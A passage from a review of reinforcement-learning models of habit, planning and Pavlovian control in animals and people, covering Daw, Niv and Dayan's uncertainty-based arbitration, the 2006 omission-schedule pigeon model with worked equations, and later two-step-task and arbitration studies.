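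Daw and colleagues also expected caching to do relatively well when one state can lead at random to many others, and tree search to do well when many states lead to one. Simon and Daw calculated that random branching harms the model-free learner, which seems to conflict with this prediction, but they assumed that the model-based learner already knew the odds and had to look only one step ahead. In a new or deep task, each additional branch adds to what the model-based learner must learn and explore.

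### Unequal rewards and brain activity

The 2005 rule compares variances and ignores how far apart the values of the available actions are. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues proposed a test of this, in which an animal has long practice choosing between two actions that earn different foods, one much better than the other. The 2005 model predicts that the animal will remain goal-directed, as it would if the foods were equally good. Keramati and colleagues predicted a habit, because they proposed that an animal plans only when better information is worth the time it takes, and here the better action is already obvious. Dickinson's older account also predicts a habit, because the animal rarely tries the worse action and so stops noticing that its rewards depend on what it does. Nobody had run this test when they proposed it.

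Daw and colleagues also predicted that neurons in each controller's brain region would reflect the action that controller ranked highest, even when the other controller was directing behavior. The animal's choices should therefore match activity in one region early in training and in another later. They looked for this pattern in other researchers' recordings from the striatum and prefrontal cortex of highly trained monkeys. Neurons in the striatum reflected the animal's choices earlier and more strongly, which suggested habitual control. But when the correct responses changed, the monkeys' relearning followed the prefrontal activity, which suggested planning. The recorded part of the striatum may also have belonged to the planning system. Most later tests of this idea have used brain imaging in people.

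Two more predictions concern dopamine, the chemical that many researchers believe carries the prediction error for cached values. Devaluing a food should not immediately change the dopamine response to a cue for that food, because that response comes from a cached value. The response to the food itself could change at once. Daw and colleagues reported that nobody had yet tested either prediction directly.

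### Limits of the model

Daw and colleagues treated the two controllers as strictly separate, mainly because damage to the brain can disable either one and leave the other working. They knew this was a simplification, since the prefrontal cortex receives dopamine and is connected to the striatum in loops. An animal might also search a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for the rest, comparing the uncertainties at each step to decide whether to keep searching. Or it could average the two controllers' estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one, instead of choosing one.

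Daw and colleagues fitted the rat data qualitatively, aiming to reproduce which conditions lead to habit but not the number of presses a minute. Their simulated rat makes one choice at a time, whereas a real rat can press at any moment and vary its speed. The model therefore cannot explain why interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules do, and Daw and colleagues conceded that Dickinson's account explains this better.

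The experiments also leave open whether goal-directed rats search a tree. They might use a simpler method, the successor representation, which caches the outcomes that tend to follow each action but not their values. An animal using either method would respond immediately to devaluation. The two methods would produce different behavior if someone moved the walls of a familiar maze, because the cached outcomes would then be wrong. Daw and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely run such experiments since Tolman's time.

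In 2005, there was little evidence about how the brain might compare the two uncertainties. Daw and colleagues named two candidate regions, the infralimbic cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The infralimbic cortex supports habits without being part of the classic habit system, so other researchers had suggested that it helps decide between the controllers. The anterior cingulate cortex seems to help detect errors and conflicts between responses. Daw and colleagues also considered that an animal might abandon a deep search because it takes too much time or energy, rather than because the result is unreliable. Held and colleagues (2025) found that people learn to choose between the two strategies in a way that fits weighing the benefits of each against the time or energy it takes.

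*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, a 2005 conference abstract by Daw, Niv and Dayan, describes a model in which two controllers pursue the same reward by different calculations. Neither controller is emotional or irrational. Daw, Niv and Dayan contrast this with theories that attribute drug abuse and failures of self-control to a struggle between a rational system and an emotional one. In their model, a habit produces the wrong action only when its cached value does not yet reflect a change.

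The model has no Pavlovian responses. In their chapter, Daw and colleagues suggested that the predictions behind such responses could come from the same tree and cache. They saw it as an advantage that they could explain, without a separate Pavlovian system, why devaluation immediately reduces visits to the tray. But in this model a prediction of food affects behavior only through the values of actions, so it does not by itself make an animal approach or peck anything.

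The 2005 account has no Pavlovian controller, so it can't explain some behavior under omission schedules. Most of the pigeons that Williams and Williams tested in 1969 kept pecking a key even though pecking it cancelled their food. Neither the habitual nor the goal-directed controller would keep a pigeon pecking in this case, whichever was more certain.

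## 2006: adding innate responses to the model, and the case for more than two routes

In 2006 Daw, Niv and Dayan joined Ben Seymour, a neuroscientist at University College London, to add Pavlovian responses to the model. They wanted a prediction of food to be able to make a pigeon peck by itself, even when the bird had learned that pecking loses the food. They kept the usual rules for learning and choosing, and added one term to the value of one action.

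### The equation for a costly peck

On each trial of an omission schedule, a key lights up. The pigeon either withholds its peck (N, for "no go") and gets grain, or pecks (G, for "go") and gets nothing. The reward r is 1 if it withholds and 0 if it pecks. The bird learns three numbers, all starting at 0:

- v, the average reward per trial, which it updates after every trial
- qN, the reward to expect from withholding, which it updates only after withholding
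- qG, the reward to expect from pecking, which it updates only after pecking

As before, the learning rate η sets the size of each update.

A purely instrumental learner compares the advantages of the two actions, qN − v and qG − v. With only two actions, the softmax rule reduces to the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0, nearly 1 for large positive numbers and nearly 0 for large negative ones. Since v cancels out when one advantage is subtracted from the other, the probability of withholding is σ(μ(qN − qG)), where μ is again the strength of the preference for the better action.

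Dayan and colleagues then treated pecking as the act that evolution has tied to the prediction of food. They gave pecking an extra pull equal to v, and gave withholding none. The Pavlovian weight ω (omega), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much this pull counts against the learned advantages:

Withhold: (1 − ω)(qN − v)

Peck: (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Subtracting the second line from the first and putting the result into the logistic function gives:

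p(withhold) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv])

Only the learned values of the two actions matter at ω = 0, and only the prediction of food matters at ω = 1. In between, the first part of the bracket favors withholding and the second favors pecking. The average reward no longer cancels out, so the bias toward pecking grows with the amount of food the bird has been getting.

The effect appears as soon as the bird first earns food. Suppose η is 0.2, μ is 5, and the pigeon withholds on its first trial. The grain raises both qN and v to 0.2, while qG stays at 0. If ω is 0.2, the bracket is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability of withholding rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If ω is 0.8, the bracket is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12, and the probability of withholding falls to 0.35, so the bird becomes more likely to peck even though withholding earned the food.

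### Where the pecking settles

After long training, qN is close to 1 and qG is close to 0. Food arrives on exactly those trials when the bird withholds, so v equals the probability of withholding, p. With μ at 5, the equation becomes:

p = σ(5[(1 − ω) − ωp])

Because p appears on both sides of the equation, the solution is the value of p that makes the two sides equal. At ω = 0.2, for example, a p of 0.955 makes the bracket 0.8 − 0.191 = 0.609. Multiplying by 5 gives 3.045, and the logistic function of 3.045 is 0.955.

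| Pavlovian weight ω | Learned preference for withholding, 1 − ω | Pull to peck, ωv | Difference | Trials on which the bird withholds and eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.191 | 0.609 | 95.5% |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.301 | −0.101 | 37.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.236 | −0.236 | 23.6% |

At ω = 2/3, the two influences are equal when the bird withholds its peck on half the trials, so it settles there whatever μ is. Even at ω = 1, where the bird ignores what it has learned about pecking, it eats on nearly a quarter of trials, because each peck lowers v.

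The pigeons Schwartz tested in 1972 pecked on 47 to 66 percent of trials. If μ was 5 for these birds, their ω was between about 0.64 and 0.85. But Dayan and colleagues did not fit the model to individual birds, and a pecking rate alone cannot determine both ω and μ.

Dayan and colleagues expected ω to be fairly high as a rule, because innate responses have survived many generations of natural selection. A higher control process might lower ω when those responses make the animal lose food, or the animal might adjust it as it learns how well they work in its environment. They did not model either process, but later researchers have proposed rules for adjusting ω and tested them in people.

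### A light that changes the route

An omission schedule allows only two actions, so Dayan and colleagues also simulated an agent moving through a maze of 8 by 12 squares. Food lay just inside an n-shaped fence, and the agent could move one square at a time in four directions. Food T steps away was worth 0.9 to the power T. For an agent ten steps from the food, a step toward it was worth 0.35, while a step away was worth 0.28 because it made the journey twelve steps long. Because these values are so close, Dayan and colleagues set μ at 40 to make the agent choose the better direction most of the time.

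They then switched on a light elsewhere in the maze, which the agent had previously learned to associate with food. The light pulled the agent toward itself, and ω again set the strength of that pull relative to the learned route to the food. When ω was small, the agent still went to the food. At intermediate values, the outcome depended on where it started. When ω was large, it went to the light first from almost anywhere in the maze. Dayan and colleagues used the term "event horizon" for the region from which the light was likely to capture the agent, which could extend a long way.

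They compared this to a person who passes a bakery on the way to work. The sight of a cream bun may interrupt the walk, or the person may choose a route that goes near the bakery in the first place.

The simulated agent knew the maze from the start, and the light had the same nominal value as the food. The agent also took the best route to the light, including any detour around the fence, which Dayan and colleagues admitted was "rather instrumental". Real Pavlovian approach may be cruder. In experiments Wolfgang Köhler described in 1925, dogs had to run around a fence to reach food on the other side. They did so when released far enough away, but when released close to the fence they ran straight toward the food and failed to reach it.

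### Why practice might make misbehavior worse

The Brelands' pigs took weeks or months to go from carrying coins to rooting them along the ground. The equation for pecking does not explain such a slow change, because with a learning rate of 0.2 all its values level off within a few dozen trials. Dayan and colleagues suggested that the gradual shift from planning to habit caused the slow change.

An animal that plans can foresee that rooting will delay its food, which should make the urge to root easier to suppress. A habit includes no such forecast, so the cached value of carrying the coin competes directly with the urge to root, as in the equation, where the instrumental controller is habitual. Pavlovian responses should therefore intrude more on habits than on planned actions, and should intrude more as practice turns actions into habits.

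Dayan and colleagues proposed testing this by damaging the brain regions that support each kind of instrumental control. If they are right, damage to the infralimbic cortex or dorsolateral striatum, which makes overtrained rats goal-directed again, should also reduce their misbehavior. Damage to the prelimbic cortex or dorsomedial striatum should make misbehavior appear earlier in training. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

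Two studies come close to testing the 2006 proposal. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine D1-Receptor-Expressing Neurons Control the Acquisition of Sign-Tracking* (2018) reports that inhibiting neurons in either part of the dorsal striatum did not change how mice learned to approach a cue for food. But the mice had no rewarded task that this approach could disrupt. In *Sign and goal tracker rats process differently the incentive salience*, Serrano-Barroso, Vargas and colleagues (2019) found that damage to the medial prefrontal cortex made more rats goal-trackers, which go to the place where food will arrive instead of to the cue. But that region includes the prelimbic and infralimbic areas, which should have opposite effects under the proposal.

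Behavioral experiments using Pavlovian-instrumental transfer offer more support. In this procedure, an animal learns separately that an action earns a reward and that a cue predicts one. The experimenter then presents the cue while the animal can perform the action, to see whether the animal works harder. Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, trained 23 mice to press two levers for two kinds of pellet. Mice on ratio schedules pressed less for a pellet they had just eaten their fill of, while mice on interval schedules did not, which suggests that their pressing was a habit.

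The mice then learned that a tone and a burst of noise each signaled one of the pellets. After eight days of this training, the sounds increased pressing only in the interval group. After eight more days, they increased it in both groups, but more in the interval group. Wiltgen and colleagues concluded that reward cues affect habits more strongly than goal-directed actions. But the groups had also learned to press under different schedules, which could have caused this difference.

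Corbit and Janak (2016), in *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking*, varied the amount of practice instead. Rats pressed a lever for alcohol for either two or eight weeks. Earlier work had shown that this pressing was goal-directed after two weeks but habitual after eight. Both groups then received the same training with a sound that signaled alcohol. The sound increased pressing in both groups, but more in the eight-week group. Rats that worked for sugar water showed the same pattern. Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, used unpleasant outcomes in an experiment on people and found that extra practice also increased a cue's effect on responses linked to the same outcome.

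Another of Corbit and Janak's experiments fits less well. Rats that pressed for alcohol heard one sound that signaled alcohol and another that signaled sugar water. Longer practice increased the effect of the alcohol sound but not of the sugar sound. If practice had simply turned pressing into a habit with no link to its outcome, it should have increased the effect of both sounds.

In all these transfer experiments, the cue made the animal do more of what it had learned to do. The 2006 prediction concerns a cue that makes the animal do something else and lose food as a result. A strong transfer effect makes this prediction more plausible, but a tone could make an animal press a lever more without making it more likely to leave the lever.

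Planning may not protect an animal much from Pavlovian influence. Dolan and Dayan suggested that Pavlovian predictions might also affect the search through future possibilities, for example by making an animal stop exploring a branch. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) presents a model that produces Pavlovian-instrumental transfer within a planning system, without a separate Pavlovian controller. *Values and actions in aversion* (Dayan and Seymour, 2009) describes Pavlovian responses as interacting directly with both goal-directed and habitual choices, sometimes helpfully and sometimes harmfully.

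### What the 2006 model leaves out

Dayan and colleagues called the pigeon model a "didactic example" and listed many of its gaps. Its only instrumental controller is habitual, so they could not use it to test their explanation for the effect of practice. They did not simulate the rise and fall of pecking over time, or cases in which Pavlovian and instrumental control favor the same act, although they thought such cooperation explains why autoshaping is a quick way to train pigeons. They also left out Pavlovian-instrumental transfer and the effects of hunger and other changes in motivation. They did not simulate learning in the maze, and they noted that animals may navigate by quite different mechanisms from those they use to learn arbitrary actions.

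Punishment is harder to model than food. A cue for food nearly always prompts approach, but a threat may make an animal withdraw, freeze or attack, so ω has no single response to strengthen. Dayan and colleagues cite a report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a leash tended to bite it more.

The weighted sum was also only one way to combine the two influences. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, a 2011 study of people, added Pavlovian and instrumental influences together before applying the softmax rule. The resulting model predicted every participant's choices better than chance, though beating chance is a modest test.

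Lesaint and colleagues raised a further problem with the 2006 model. The modeler decides in advance that pecking is the Pavlovian act and gives it a pull equal to the average reward, but the model does not specify whether pecking a second, harmless key should get the same pull. It therefore cannot explain why pigeons moved their pecks to a harmless key, or why they preferred a key that lit up just before food to one that was always lit. Lesaint and colleagues solved this by giving each object its own value.

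Real animals can also respond in ways that fall between pecking and holding back. According to *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance*, rats that lose food when they move a lever learn to bite and grab it less, but still turn toward it and sniff it. In the model, these rats would count as having withheld the response, even though the cue still attracts them.

### Two accounts with two routes

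Dayan and colleagues presented their model as an alternative to theories of self-control that divide the mind into an emotional part and a reasoning part. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue had proposed such a theory in economics in *Animal Spirits* (2004). In their model, behavior results from the interaction between a deliberative system, which assesses options "with a broad, goal-based perspective", and an affective system, which includes emotions and motivational drives.

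As Dayan and colleagues summarize the theory, the deliberative system has both long-term and short-term goals. The affective system has only short-term goals, which become more powerful when a reward is close. The deliberative system can override the affective system through willpower, but this takes effort. This could explain why a person who plans to diet still eats the cake on the table. It could also explain some cases of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones, so people's preferences change as a reward gets near.

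The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls instead separates a reasoning system from an evolutionarily old, emotion-based system that pursues rewards defined by the genes, such as food, warmth and social reputation (*Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, 2019). The emotional system often relies on rules of thumb, such as being very sensitive to losses. In *Emotion and Decision-Making Explained* (2015), Rolls distinguishes an explicit route, which uses language to plan several steps ahead, from an implicit route, which includes both stimulus-response habits and actions learned for their outcomes.

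Rolls argued in 2017 that reasoning lets people, and perhaps some other primates, reject rewards specified by their genes in favor of their own long-term interests. The explicit route, which does the reasoning, can therefore pursue different goals from the implicit route. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) suggests that the implicit route is useful when an animal must react quickly or when a choice involves too many factors to reason about, and that the explicit route should take over when the implicit one keeps making errors.

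The table applies each scheme to four cases. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue wrote about human economic behavior, so placing a pigeon or a rat in their scheme requires some interpretation.

| Behavior | Dayan and colleagues | Loewenstein and O'Donoghue | Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pigeon pecks a light that predicts grain | Pavlovian | Affective | Fixed action pattern |
| A rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants | Habitual | No clear place | Implicit |
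| A rat stops pressing once it no longer wants the food | Goal-directed | Elements of both | Implicit |
| A person reasons in words and gives up a treat | Goal-directed | Deliberative | Explicit |

### What the third controller adds

A pigeon pecking at a light that predicts food and an overtrained rat both seem to act automatically, but they respond differently when the experimenter changes the rules. A habit should fade when the action stops bringing reward, but pigeons peck even on an omission schedule, where pecking cancels the food. To eliminate the pecking, an experimenter has to remove the light or stop it from predicting food. A theory that classifies both behaviors as automatic does not predict this difference.

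Automatic behavior need not be emotional either. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, present the influences of automatic processes and emotion as separate points. Rolls argues that a well-practiced habit involves little emotion, because the stimulus triggers the response without the animal first evaluating the reward.

The 2006 model also explains conflict between controllers differently from Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's theory, in which the two systems have different goals. In the 2006 model, the Pavlovian and instrumental controllers assign value to the same grain, but the Pavlovian one can produce only a few fixed responses, mainly approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues cite evidence that rats will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that has been paired with food. Both controllers assign value to the light, and the rat presses the lever to make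 it appear and approaches it once it does.

A preference for immediate reward cannot explain the pigeons' pecking. On an omission schedule, pecking brings no food at all, not even a small meal now in place of a larger one later. A system that valued only rewards in the next few seconds would still do best by waiting for the grain.

The fixed response also helps explain differences between species. Lesaint and colleagues describe an experiment in which four squirrel monkeys lost food by pressing a lit key. Only one kept pressing, and only in early sessions, though the monkeys still turned toward the key and sometimes approached it. Pigeons eat by pecking, but pressing a key is unlike the way a monkey eats. The monkeys may also have been better at controlling the urge.

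Goal-directed behavior in rats is the hardest case for a division of control into deliberative and affective systems. A rat that stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the pellets is using knowledge of what the lever does, as a deliberative system would. But when it does press, it is motivated by hunger for food it can have in a few seconds, which belongs to the affective system. Dayan and colleagues matched the deliberative system to instrumental control as a whole, then pointed out that instrumental control includes habits, which involve no deliberation.

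Rolls assigns both goal-directed and habitual behavior in rats to the implicit route, although outcome devaluation and brain damage separate the two kinds of behavior. The 2012 paper *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* called the implicit side the "more automatic system", which suits habits better than goal-directed actions. The corresponding passage from 2023 refers instead to "goal-based and habit-based systems".

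### The case for two routes

Defenders of two routes can reply that each route may contain several mechanisms. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Rolls lists five levels of control: reflexes, learned bodily responses and approach, habits, goal-directed actions, and reasoning with language. The boundary between the last two still matters, because a person who reasons in words can examine a plan step by step and correct it. The three-controller scheme puts this kind of reasoning in the same category as a hungry rat's goal-directed actions. Rolls also warns that reward processing is organized very differently in rodents and primates, so studies of brain damage in rats may be a poor guide to how control over decisions is divided in humans.

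Rolls also argues from evolution in *Precis of Emotion and Decision-Making Explained* (2014) that it is simpler and more efficient for genes to specify goals than to specify every action. An animal can then learn whatever action obtains the goal. Rolls accepts that birds' pecking is a fixed action pattern but considers such patterns less common in primates. If so, a separate controller for innate acts may matter much more in pigeons than in people.

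Models of the pigeon experiments do not establish the number of controllers either. Lesaint and colleagues used a model with only two systems. They describe the planning system's choices as rational and the object-valuing system's as more impulsive, which sounds much like a two-route theory. They add that the first system need not plan, because one with cached values would have produced similar results. Explaining the omission experiments therefore requires a Pavlovian controller and some kind of instrumental one. The reason for dividing the instrumental controller into habitual and goal-directed ones comes from devaluation experiments.

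This reply works if "two routes" is a broad grouping that separates verbal reasoning from everything else, but not if each route is meant to be a single mechanism, because animals can lose habits, goal-directed actions or Pavlovian responses separately. *Animal Spirits* described two systems, but a later version of the model, *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, refers to affective and deliberative "processes", which fits the broad grouping.

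Two-route theories also cover conflicts that the 2006 model does not. All its controllers value the same things, so it cannot describe a person who knows exactly how to get a reward but decides on reflection not to want it. Dayan and colleagues suggested that many failures of self-control come from Pavlovian approach to something nearby, such as the cream bun, and that what people call will is effortful planning that overrides simpler kinds of control. But they acknowledged that people also discount the future hyperbolically in purely cognitive tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

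## Since 2011: tests and rivals of arbitration between habit and planning

A devaluation test measures each animal once, after training. To see how cached values and planning share control from one choice to the next, researchers needed a task in which the best action keeps changing. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced such a task for people, usually called the two-step task, in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Dozens of laboratories have since used it.

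### A rare route to a reward

A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen on 70 percent of trials and a blue screen on 30 percent, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these pays a coin with its own probability, which drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. The player has to keep learning which of the four final symbols pays best, while the odds linking A and B to the screens stay the same.

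Suppose the player values everything at 0.5, chooses A and lands on the blue screen, which is the rare result. The player picks one of the blue symbols and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of that blue symbol rises to 0.6. A learner that relies on cached values also credits the win to its first choice, so A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, and the learner chooses A again. A planner instead works out the value of each first choice from the odds:

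A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner switches to B, because B is the more likely way back to the blue screen.

| Previous trial | Cached learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common screen, coin | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Rare screen, coin | Repeat | Switch |
| Common screen, no coin | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, no coin | Switch | Repeat |

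Seventeen people each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. As a group, they showed the patterns expected from both habit and planning. Winning a coin made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare screen. Of the 17, 14 showed a reliable effect of reward, 10 showed the planner's pattern, and 7 showed both.

Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes the two values:

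Q = w × Q(planned) + (1 − w) × Q(cached)

The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39. In the example above, this weight gives A a value of 0.573 and B a value of 0.527, so a typical player would still lean toward A. The model kept w constant for each person throughout the session, so the experiment gave evidence of a mixture but did not test the 2005 variance rule or any other rule for setting w.

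In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, matched prediction errors based on a mixture of cached and planned values, with more of the planned values in people who planned more. This was surprising because prediction errors from a separate cached-value system should have reflected cached values alone. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help train the cached values, so the two systems would exchange information before competing for control. Critics later found flaws in the analyses behind such mixed signals. Using a more suitable analysis, they found no evidence of cached-value errors in that region.

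### Planners with the wrong model

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, also challenged the behavioral result. As *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* recounts, some participants in their study of habits had behaved in a way that neither cached values nor planning could explain. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about musicians who traveled to two mountains and played for genies to earn gold coins. The story gave a physical reason for every rare transition. With these instructions, people planned, and cached values had little or no influence on their choices.

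A planner with a mistaken model can easily look like a mixture of planning and habit. For example, a planner that treats rare screens as flukes might use a learning rate of 0.2 after a common screen but only 0.05 after a rare one. If all values start at 0.5, a coin after a common screen gives the first choice an advantage of 0.04 over the alternative, while a coin after a rare screen gives it a disadvantage of only 0.01. Averaged over both kinds of screen, a coin makes this planner more likely to repeat its choice. That is the standard sign of cached values, even though this planner has no cached values.

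Conversely, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that small changes to the task's design can make a learner with only cached values look like a planner.

Hare and Feher da Silva's main result has not fully held up. When other researchers gave 59 students the magic-carpet story, the students showed a mixture of planning and cached values. Excluding those who failed a questionnaire about the rules made no meaningful difference. The students clearly planned less than participants in the 2020 experiment, but their tendency to repeat rewarded choices was not significantly stronger. Another 59 students saw each symbol in a fixed position, so the same choice always needed the same key, and they repeated rewarded choices slightly more. A link between a symbol and a particular movement may therefore contribute to the effect.

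*Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia, 2022) reports an experiment in which 67 healthy volunteers were told almost nothing about a simplified task. They started with four circles on a screen and had to discover what the keys did. At first, they repeated choices that had been rewarded, and after 900 trials only 10 of them were planning. The experimenters then explained the task to 41 of the volunteers who were not yet planning. Of these, 21 began to plan, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation.

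False beliefs about the task are unlikely to explain this early behavior. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues simulated three kinds of planner with such beliefs, and all three fitted the choices worse than the standard models did. Even in the first session, the volunteers could anticipate the next step, but they did not use that knowledge to choose. They pressed the second key 399 milliseconds after the common circle lit up, compared with 514 milliseconds after the rare one.

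In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), 21 people who did not know which feature of a symbol determined the next screen also showed a group-level effect of reward but not of planning. A reanalysis of several data sets, *Active inference and the two-step task* (2022), found more planning in the two that used story instructions than in the others. These experiments suggest that people plan when they understand how the task works, and otherwise repeat choices that were rewarded. They do not establish whether cached values still influence someone who understands the task well.

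Repeating a choice that was rewarded on the last trial may also have little to do with habit as animal researchers define it. Habits should strengthen with practice, but Daw and colleagues found no such trend during their session, and longer training has made people plan more on this task. People who plan more on it also adjust more when an outcome is devalued, but the influence of cached values on their choices does not predict how habitual they are in a devaluation test. This matters for research that uses the task to measure habit, such as *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (2025), which relies on a version with spaceships and planets.

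### Reliability from prediction errors

The 2005 rule requires the brain to keep a probability distribution for every action, which takes a lot of computation for a process meant to save effort. In 2014, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed a simpler rule in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, in which each system's reliability depends on how wrong its recent predictions have been.

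The cached system makes reward prediction errors, while the planning system makes state prediction errors, which measure how unexpected the next situation was. If the planner gave one of two rooms a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1 when the player arrives there and 0.9 when the player arrives in the other room. Even if these probabilities are correct, the average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the planner correctly gives both rooms a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.5 every time.

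Each system has a reliability, based on a running record of these errors, that rises as the errors shrink. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) explain in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* that the reliabilities set the rates at which control moves from planning to cached values and back. These rates determine the probability of relying on planning, which the brain uses to combine the values from both systems. Control therefore shifts gradually rather than switching suddenly to the more reliable system.

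The 2014 rule differs from the 2005 rule in how it treats risk. If a planner has learned that a coin is fair, its estimate of the odds has a small variance, but it still mispredicts half the tosses. Only the 2005 rule would treat this planner as reliable. The same difference might help explain Bouton's finding that rats stay goal-directed when only half of the tones bring food. The cached system would keep making reward prediction errors and so would never become reliable. But if food counts as a situation to predict, the planner would also keep making errors, and the 2014 rule would no longer clearly favor planning.

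Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes how Lee and colleagues tested the idea. People in a scanner chose left or right twice to move through rooms, and collected the red, yellow or blue coins in the last one. Before each round they learned which colors they could exchange for money. In some rounds only one color counted. Changing that color works like devaluation because it makes some coins worthless without changing the route to them. In other rounds every color counted, which favored cached values. The experimenters also varied how reliably each choice led to a given room.

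The model with reliability-based control matched people's choices better than the alternatives tested. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of both the habit and planning systems. The connection between these regions and the posterior putamen, which is active when people use cached values, changed depending on which system was more reliable. The researchers found no such change for the regions involved in planning. John O'Doherty, who led the study, suggested that habit might be the default and that the arbitrator brings in planning by suppressing habit.

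In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim and colleagues replicated the main imaging result in 22 people. They reported that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the higher of the two systems' reliabilities more closely than it tracked the reliability of either system alone.

Brain activity can track reliability without controlling anything. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested for control by passing a weak current through the left side of the same general area. Current meant to excite the region and current meant to inhibit it shifted people in opposite directions between planning and cached values. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*,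 had already reduced planning by disrupting a nearby region on the right. That result shows only that planning needs the region, because disrupting a planner would have the same effect as disrupting an arbitrator. Shifts in both directions are better evidence for an arbitrator, though the excitatory current might simply have improved planning.

### Planning only when it is worth the trouble

The reliability rule does not account for the time planning takes. Keramati and colleagues proposed in 2011 that an animal plans only if the reward it could gain by knowing more exceeds the reward it would lose by taking the time to plan.

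Suppose a rat is sure that a lever is worth 0.6, while a chain is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. Without further thought, the rat would press the lever. A search would reveal the chain's true value, and half the time the rat would then gain 0.2 by switching, so the search is worth 0.1 on average. If the search takes two seconds and the rat usually gets 0.03 a second, it forgoes 0.06 by searching, so it should search. After long practice, the rat might have narrowed the chain's value to between 0.45 and 0.55. A search could no longer change its choice, so it acts on cached values. It would do the same if the chain were worth either 0 or 0.5, because the lever is better in both cases, even though the rat is still very unsure of the chain's value.

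The best evidence for this account is how long animals take to choose. The account explains why practiced rats stop hesitating at a fork in a maze, and why choices take longer when there are more options. The hesitation seems to involve a search. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats that look back and forth more are better learners, and damage to the hippocampus, which helps animals represent places, eliminates this behavior.

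Kool, Cushman and Gershman's *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018) emphasizes mental effort. In their account, the brain records how much reward each system has earned in the present task, subtracts a penalty from the planning system's total, and favors the system with the higher result. The penalty reflects planning's slower decisions and its use of mental capacity that could have gone to other tasks.

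Planning needs that capacity. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played the two-step task. On some trials they also had to remember two numbers that differed in value and printed size, and report afterward which side the larger number had appeared on. People showed almost no planning on those trials. This alone doesn't show that they weigh the effort of planning against its benefits, because they may have been unable to plan.

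Testing how habit and planning are weighed against each other requires a task in which planning earns more reward. When Kool and colleagues simulated the original two-step task with players ranging from pure planners to pure cached learners, planners earned no more than the others. The final symbols differ too little in value, and the rare transitions often prevent a good first choice from leading to the better symbols. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) introduced a version that starts from one of two screens, both leading to the same two final places. A planner who discovers that one place has become more rewarding can use this from either start, while a cached learner has to discover it separately for each. The 406 people tested planned more on the new version than on the original.

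In later experiments, Kool and colleagues announced before some trials that the points would count five times as much. People planned more on those trials in the version of the task that rewards planning, but not in the original task. The reliability rule does not predict this, because a notice about the stakes gives no information about how accurate either system is. People have also relied more on cached values when a task needed a deeper search but offered no greater reward for accuracy.

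In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested 144 people on a similar task, with two different starting points and two final places whose rewards kept changing. Their results also fit this kind of weighing.

Two findings are hard to explain with an account based on effort. Kim and colleagues found that people planned more when the second step offered four options instead of two, although they had expected people to give up planning. People returned to cached values only when the transitions were also unpredictable. Perhaps they had more to gain from planning when there were more options, but the cost-benefit account could predict this only with a separate measure of the gain. Clearer instructions for the two-step task have also increased planning while reducing mental effort. For someone who understands the task, planning may be easier than keeping track of the rewards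 from each symbol.

### Repetition without reward

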